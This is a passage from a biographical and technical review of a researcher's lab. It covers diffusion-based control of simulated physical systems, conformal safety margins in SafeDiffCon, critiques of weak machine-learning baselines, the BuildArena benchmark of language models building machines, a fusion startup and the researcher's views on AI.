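In *DiffPhyCon*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the method from designs, which are fixed at the start, to systems that need control throughout. Their diffusion model learns a system's trajectories together with sequences of control signals, such as the flapping of a simulated jellyfish. It then optimizes the whole control sequence and trajectory together. A controller that works step by step is more likely to make an early gain that leads to a larger loss later.

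The recorded controls are often far from optimal, and a model trained on them tends to produce similar ones. Wei and colleagues split the learned probability into two parts and weakened the first:

p(w)^γ · p(u|w), with γ between 0 and 1

The first part describes which controls are common in the data, and the second describes how the system responds to them. If one control sequence is 100 times rarer than another, setting γ to 0.5 makes it only 10 times rarer, without changing the physics in the second part. In practice, this adjustment requires a second network, trained on the controls alone. It also pushes the search towards controls for which the training data has few examples of the system's response, so the physics is likely to be least reliable there.

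The tests were simulations of a one-dimensional flow equation, the jellyfish and a cloud of smoke. DiffPhyCon beat widely used classical controllers on all three. It is less clear how it compares with the best learned controllers, because the abstract says it outperforms them and the introduction calls it "competitive". It made the jellyfish close fast and open slowly, which agrees with earlier findings in fluid dynamics.

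A plan made entirely in advance can't react to unexpected events. The lab's follow-up, *CL-DiffPhyCon* (2024), uses feedback from the system while it runs. It still trains only on recorded data, and it has no formal bound on how far its controls may be from the best ones.

### The problem of weak baselines

A speedup means little if the slower method was a poor choice. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method on equations related to fluids. They judged that 60 of them, or 79%, had made an unfair comparison. They applied two rules:

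- Compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A solver can also run faster if it is allowed to make larger errors.
- Compare with a numerical method that is efficient for the problem at hand.

LE-PDE is one of the 60. McGreivy and Hakim accepted PhiFlow as an efficient enough solver, but the 840× speedup breaks the first rule because PhiFlow was running at full accuracy. Halving the resolution of a three-dimensional simulation leaves an eighth of the cells and often allows time steps twice as long, so the solver may run about 16 times faster. McGreivy and Hakim did not rerun this case, and the speedup at equal accuracy is unknown.

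The 15× figure has a different problem, a weak baseline, because the LE-PDE paper copied its classical running times from the MP-PDE paper. McGreivy and Hakim did rerun two of the MP-PDE paper's tests, and found that a good classical solver was about 1,000 times faster than MP-PDE. One of these tests was Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid that forms shock waves. LE-PDE was about 10 times faster than MP-PDE on this equation, so it would be roughly 100 times slower than the classical solver. The estimate is rough because the hardware and the accuracy differed.

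Surrogates did better in two dimensions. The original Fourier neural operator paper claimed a speedup of up to 1,000 times. McGreivy and Hakim compared the operator with a stronger solver and still found it 7 times faster, though the operator ran on a GPU and the solver on a laptop processor. LE-PDE's speed was similar to the Fourier neural operator's on that type of flow, so it may also be modestly faster than a strong solver there.

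The review left out flows of several fluids, design and control problems, and anything published after 1 April 2023, so it doesn't cover the reservoir simulator or the diffusion work. But the same questions apply to both. The reservoir comparison was between an approximate network running on a GPU and a full-accuracy solver running on ordinary processors.

McGreivy and Hakim also recommend counting the computation used for training. The reservoir network took about two days to train on several GPUs and saves between 25 and 349 seconds per run, so it would take roughly 500 to 7,000 runs just to make up for the training time. An oil company might do that many runs if it were comparing thousands of well layouts, but not if it were studying only a few.

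A strong baseline for inverse design would be an optimiser that uses a real solver. Engineers have long optimised designs this way with the adjoint method, which calculates gradients through a conventional simulation. In the main tests of *Compositional Generative Inverse Design*, however, every competing method searched with a learned surrogate, and the real solver was used only to score the results. The tests therefore show that the method improves on other neural networks, but not whether it improves on established engineering practice.

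### Testing on real measurements

All of these papers also treat a simulator's output as the truth. *RealPDEBench* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for testing surrogates on real experiments. It pairs each real experiment with a simulation under the same conditions, for a total of 736 recordings and simulations. It covers flow past a foil and past cylinders that are fixed, moved in a controlled way or vibrating in the current, as well as a flame burning ammonia and methane.

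For the four water flows, the team added glass beads a hundredth of a millimetre wide to a water tunnel. A laser lit a thin sheet of the water while high-speed cameras tracked the beads to measure the velocity across the sheet. For the flame, a camera recorded the light from a molecule that forms during burning. Camera noise and uneven inflow affect real data like these, which also leave out quantities that the instruments can't measure. Simulations don't have these problems, but they simplify the physics and add numerical errors.

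Hu and colleagues trained each model in three ways: on real data, on simulated data, and on simulated data followed by real data. They always tested on real data. They found significant differences between the simulations and the measurements, but training on simulations first consistently made the models more accurate and let them learn faster from the real data. This supports using cheaper simulations for most of the training and a few expensive experiments to correct it.

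RealPDEBench answers one part of McGreivy and Hakim's critique, their doubt that learned solvers stay accurate outside their training conditions. Measurements are a harder test of this than more output from the same simulator. They also make it possible to check whether a learned model is more accurate than the solver, as a model trained on measurements of a real flame could be. When the solver's output defines the truth, a surrogate can at best equal the solver's accuracy.

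The main complaint was about speed, which the benchmark does little to address. One of its ten baselines is a traditional method, but its metrics cover prediction error, physical patterns and the benefit of training on simulations first. None compares the models' running time with that of an efficient solver at equal accuracy.

McGreivy and Hakim had also called for public challenge problems that were set by specialists in the field and had a clear way to check the answers. In 2026 Wu's lab announced a competition along these lines at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, with data from real physical systems and $21,000 in prizes.

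## Safety work, present role and public views, 2024 to 2026

Two years before that competition, Wu helped organise a workshop on safe generative AI at the same conference, in Vancouver on 15 December 2024. The conference listing, *Safe Generative AI* by Liu, Pan and colleagues, gives eight organisers: Dianbo Liu, Ling Pan, Wu, Bonaventure Dossou, Emmanuel Bengio, Yilun Du, Dinghuai Zhang and Yoshua Bengio. Yoshua Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning who often warns about the risks of advanced AI. Du had worked with Wu on *Compositional Generative Inverse Design*.

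The website of the Safe Generative AI Workshop (2024) opened with the statement that "many AI researchers believe" advanced AI could put human society at risk, especially if it becomes smarter than humans. The conference listing omits this sentence and gives a more practical reason for the workshop: products such as ChatGPT had raised safety concerns, and no workshop had focused on them in the previous two years. Eight people were responsible for these texts, and the sentence about risk describes what other researchers believe, so it doesn't show how large Wu thinks the risk is.

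The Safe Generative AI Workshop's *Call for Papers* (2024) suggested ten topics. Most concerned problems with present-day models, such as biased content, privacy and adversarial attacks. One was safe exploration, "e.g., for scientific discovery". None was specifically about systems smarter than humans, though the list was open-ended. Two of the topics, poor robustness outside the training conditions and overconfidence in generated output, were problems that had already spoiled designs made with surrogate models in Wu's field.

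### Keeping a physical system within limits

DiffPhyCon, the lab's 2024 control method, looked for the controls that best achieved a goal without limiting what happened along the way. In *From Uncertain to Safe*, Hu, Qian and colleagues (2025) introduced SafeDiffCon, which adds the limit that a safety score s must stay at or below a chosen value s₀. In one test, s is the share of smoke that drifts into a hazardous area, and s₀ is 10%.

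The diffusion model predicts s before anyone runs the plan, and the prediction may be too low. To find out how wrong it tends to be, the researchers turned to conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out data to put an error bound with a stated coverage probability on a model's predictions. The basic version works like this:

1. Set aside some of the recorded data as a calibration set and train the model on the rest.
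2. For each calibration case, predict the score and note how far it is from the true one.
3. Sort these errors. With n cases and an accepted error rate α, take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), counting from the smallest. With 99 cases and a 10% error rate, this is the 90th smallest error.
4. Use that error, Q, as the margin around every new prediction.

If a new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 errors. In 90 of those positions, it is no larger than Q. The true score is therefore within Q of the prediction at least 90% of the time, regardless of how the model works. If Q is 0.03, a plan's predicted share of smoke entering the hazardous area should be at most 7%.

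SafeDiffCon builds this margin into a penalty,

W = max(s + Q − s₀, 0) + γJ

where J is again the goal and γ is its weight. The safety term is zero as long as the predicted score plus the margin stays within the limit.

The researchers first retrain the diffusion model on its old data, weighting each example by e^(−W). An example with a penalty of 0.7 counts about half as much as one with no penalty. When the model gets a specific task, W also steers the denoising steps, as J alone did in DiffPhyCon. The program then adjusts the network to lower W on the plans it has just produced, and repeats this a few times.

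### Three simulated tests

The simplest test used Burgers' equation and limited the squared velocity at every point. In the smoke test, the controller could push the fluid only around the edges and had to steer the smoke to an exit at the top. More than half of the training runs (53.1%) had broken the 10% limit.

The third test simulated a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion reactor that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. The controller had to maintain target values for the plasma's pressure relative to the magnetic field and for a measure of how its current is distributed. It also had to keep q95, which describes how the field lines wind around the ring near the plasma's edge, above 4.98. Of the training runs, 71% were unsafe.

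| Test | SafeDiffCon | Best competitor with no unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, SafeDiffCon | Unsafe runs without the margin Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burgers' equation, control error | 0.0011 | 0.0074 | 0% | 30% |
| Smoke reaching the exit | 35% | none | 0% | 12% |
| Tokamak, control error | 0.0094 | 0.0261 | 0% | 28% |

According to the abstract, only SafeDiffCon satisfies all the safety constraints. That is true of the three tests combined, but four competitors also had no unsafe runs on Burgers' equation, and three had none on the tokamak. SafeDiffCon controlled the system more accurately than any of these competitors.

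In the smoke experiment, greater safety meant that less smoke reached the exit. Three competing methods got about 70% of it there, twice as much as SafeDiffCon, but between 18% and 88% of their runs broke the safety limit. When Hu and colleagues raised γ from 0.01 to 0.1, SafeDiffCon delivered 50% of the smoke, but 2% of its runs became unsafe.

Both the margin and the final fine-tuning help keep the runs safe. Without the fine-tuning, 40% of the Burgers runs and 50% of the tokamak runs were unsafe, which is worse than without Q.

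All the reported shares of unsafe runs are multiples of 2%, which is consistent with 50 runs per test. If each test had 50 runs, a method with no unsafe runs could still have a true unsafe rate of almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

### What the guarantee assumes

In its summary of the paper, Westlake University promises a "provable guarantee". The ranking argument holds only if new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. A controller breaks this condition by design, because it searches for plans that are safer and more effective than the recorded ones, and the model may make larger errors on such plans.

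Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues published a partial remedy in 2019. It weights each calibration case by how much more common such cases are in the new data than in the old. Suppose the nine cases with the largest errors resemble the controller's plans, so they and the new case each get a weight of five, while the other 90 cases each get a weight of one. The total weight is 90 + 45 + 5 = 140. The bound has to cover 90% of this, or 126, so it moves from the 90th smallest error to the 98th.

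Hu and colleagues base their proof on this remedy, but their method departs from its conditions in several ways:

- **Overlap.** Any plan the controller might produce must also be possible in the calibration data, because no weighting can make up for cases that never occur there. The theorem as printed assumes the reverse, that the controller could produce anything in the calibration data. This is probably a slip.
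- **Weights.** The exact weights are hard to compute, so the program uses e^(−W). The paper proves that this rarely changes the bound if the model's distribution stays close to that of the recorded data. But fine-tuning is meant to move the model away from those data.
- **Independence.** The new cases must be independent of the calibration set. However, the program uses Q to train the model and choose the plans, so the calibration cases influence the plans they are supposed to check. A second calibration set, kept aside until the end, would avoid this.
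- **The formula for Q.** The paper defines Q by multiplying each error by its weight, whereas the standard method gives the weight to the error's probability. The weights add up to 1, so with 99 equal weights this definition would shrink the margin to a 99th of its proper size. Another theorem in the paper uses the standard form, so the definition may be only a mistake in notation. If the code follows it literally, Q is not a 90% bound.

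The test runs are therefore better evidence for SafeDiffCon than the theorem is. Even if the 90% guarantee held, it would be weak for a reactor, because plasma disruptions can damage a device worth billions of dollars, as Hu and colleagues note. Raising the coverage to 95% barely changed the tokamak results, but the calibration cases came from a simulator, so the margin doesn't include the simulator's errors. Hu and colleagues leave "stricter coverage" to future work.

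"Safe" in this paper means that a measurable quantity stays within a limit an engineer chose in advance. The workshop's opening sentence was about systems smarter than humans, which might cause harm that nobody has thought to measure, with no past cases to calibrate on. SafeDiffCon doesn't address that problem or claim to address it.

### BuildArena and the lab's agenda

The lab's plans now go well beyond physics. Westlake University divides them into core AI, physical sciences and life science. The core AI work includes new generative models, "self-evolving AI architectures" and "generalist AI scientists and AI engineers". In the physical sciences, the plans add underwater robots to the work on fluids and plasmas. In life science, they include virtual cells, which are AI models of living cells.

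*BuildArena* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2025), one of the lab's projects, tests how close language models are to being engineers by having them build vehicles, bridges and rockets from ready-made parts in Besiege, a construction game with realistic physics. Besiege has no text interface, so the team wrote a library that reproduces its building rules and accepts written commands. After each command, the library either describes the new state of the structure or rejects the step and gives the reason.

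One copy of the model plans the machine, a second drafts it and a third reviews the draft. A fourth then chooses each building step, and a fifth turns that step into a command. The game tests the finished machine by putting increasing weight on a bridge or firing the water cannons that propel a rocket. Nine models each made 64 attempts at every task.

| Share of successful attempts | Easy | Medium | Hard |
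| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles, GPT-5 | 78.1% | 23.4% | 26.6% |
| Vehicles, best other model | 25.0% | 4.7% | 15.6% |
| Bridges, GPT-5 | 85.9% | 59.4% | 10.9% |
| Bridges, best other model | 46.9% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Rockets, GPT-5 | 95.3% | 10.9% | 17.2% |
| Rockets, best other model | 31.2% | 31.2% | 3.1% |

The levels differ in the type of task as well as its size. The easy rocket task requires only an engine that produces more thrust than its own weight. In the hard one, the model has to build an engine and a frame separately, join them and get the assembled rocket off the ground.

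The most common errors were placing a part where it overlapped another and attaching a part to a face that was already in use. Xia and colleagues conclude that the models often fail to track how the structure has changed. Showing the models an example of a strong bridge made their results worse, with GPT-5's success rate on the easy bridge falling from 85.9% to 65.6%. The authors think the models copied the example instead of designing their own bridge.

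In the main tests, the models got no feedback on how their machines performed. When the researchers provided it, every attempt at the easy bridge that had first failed succeeded within five rounds. On the medium rocket, three models that had started at 0% each succeeded on some attempts. The authors call these case studies preliminary.

The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are an outdated measure of what AI can build. The lab has since opened a harder challenge, BuildArena 2.0, in which people work with AI agents to build rockets that can orbit the Earth. The prize pool is $1,000, according to Westlake University.

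### UniForce AI

In the BuildArena paper, Wu and Tian Xia list a second affiliation, UniForce AI (原力引擎, also translated "Force Engine"). According to DeepTech, Wu founded the company in January 2026 and became its chief scientist. It plans to combine generative simulation, intelligent control and teams of AI agents to handle systems in which several physical processes strongly affect one another. It is starting with nuclear fusion.

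Wu's lab had already worked on systems in which several processes interact. Westlake University describes a 2025 method, M2PDE, that trains on simulations of separate processes and then predicts how they behave together. This could save a lot of computation, because coupled simulations need more of it than separate ones.

Yang (2026) reported on 26 August, in *原力引擎完成近5000万元融资*, that UniForce had raised nearly 50 million yuan (about $7 million). Two state-backed Shanghai investors led the round with Fudan University's venture arm, an earlier investor. Eastmoney (东方财富网), in *原力引擎完成天使+轮近5000万融资* (2026), reported the same sum and said the money would go mainly to developing the company's simulation and control software, testing it on fusion devices, and finding customers in energy and advanced manufacturing.

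The company's claims are hard to assess so far. DeepTech reports that UniForce is working closely with leading fusion and energy companies, but doesn't name them or give any results. The tokamak results in the SafeDiffCon paper come from a simulator, and the new money is meant partly to pay for tests on real devices.

Wu chose fusion because he thinks it may be a "root problem" (根问题), one whose solution makes dozens or hundreds of others solvable. He told DeepTech that simulating fusion plasmas across many scales, and controlling them under extreme conditions, might be engineering's equivalent of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

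The comparison is less favourable on data. AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures in a public database, and its developers could test it in a regular blind competition. There are far fewer fusion devices, they differ from one another, and a future power plant would have to run in conditions that none of them has sustained. Like SafeDiffCon, a model calibrated on existing devices would have to make predictions for cases unlike its calibration data. Wu could answer that this is why better simulation is needed, and that a method good enough for plasma would probably help with easier systems too.

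### Views on intelligence and AI risk

Wu told DeepTech that building an AI physicist is the first step towards artificial general intelligence. So far, general ability has more or less come first, and researchers have then applied it to physics. The AI agents that found the new water-wave formula in 2026 ran on general-purpose language models, which their developers had not designed specifically for physics. Wu's order could still prove right if general intelligence is defined more strictly, as requiring a system to discover compact laws for itself.

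Wu also describes intelligence as the ability to adapt quickly to new environments, and sees learning only from static data as a bottleneck for language models. Pretraining fits this description, since the model learns to predict existing text. But by 2026 the developers of leading models also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, often by writing and running code, and training makes the approaches that worked more likely.

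The remaining gap mostly concerns the physical world, where trying something out is slower and more expensive than running a program. The feedback experiments in BuildArena give Wu's view some support, since models did better once they received feedback on how their machines had failed. But he might have expected these models to do poorly, and they improved within a few rounds without retraining.

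Wu has high hopes for the technology and sees fusion and space as future sources of abundance. He has made no known public statement of his own on extinction risk, a pause in AI development or AI regulation. He made the warnings in the workshop text and the AI Feynman 2.0 paper jointly with others.
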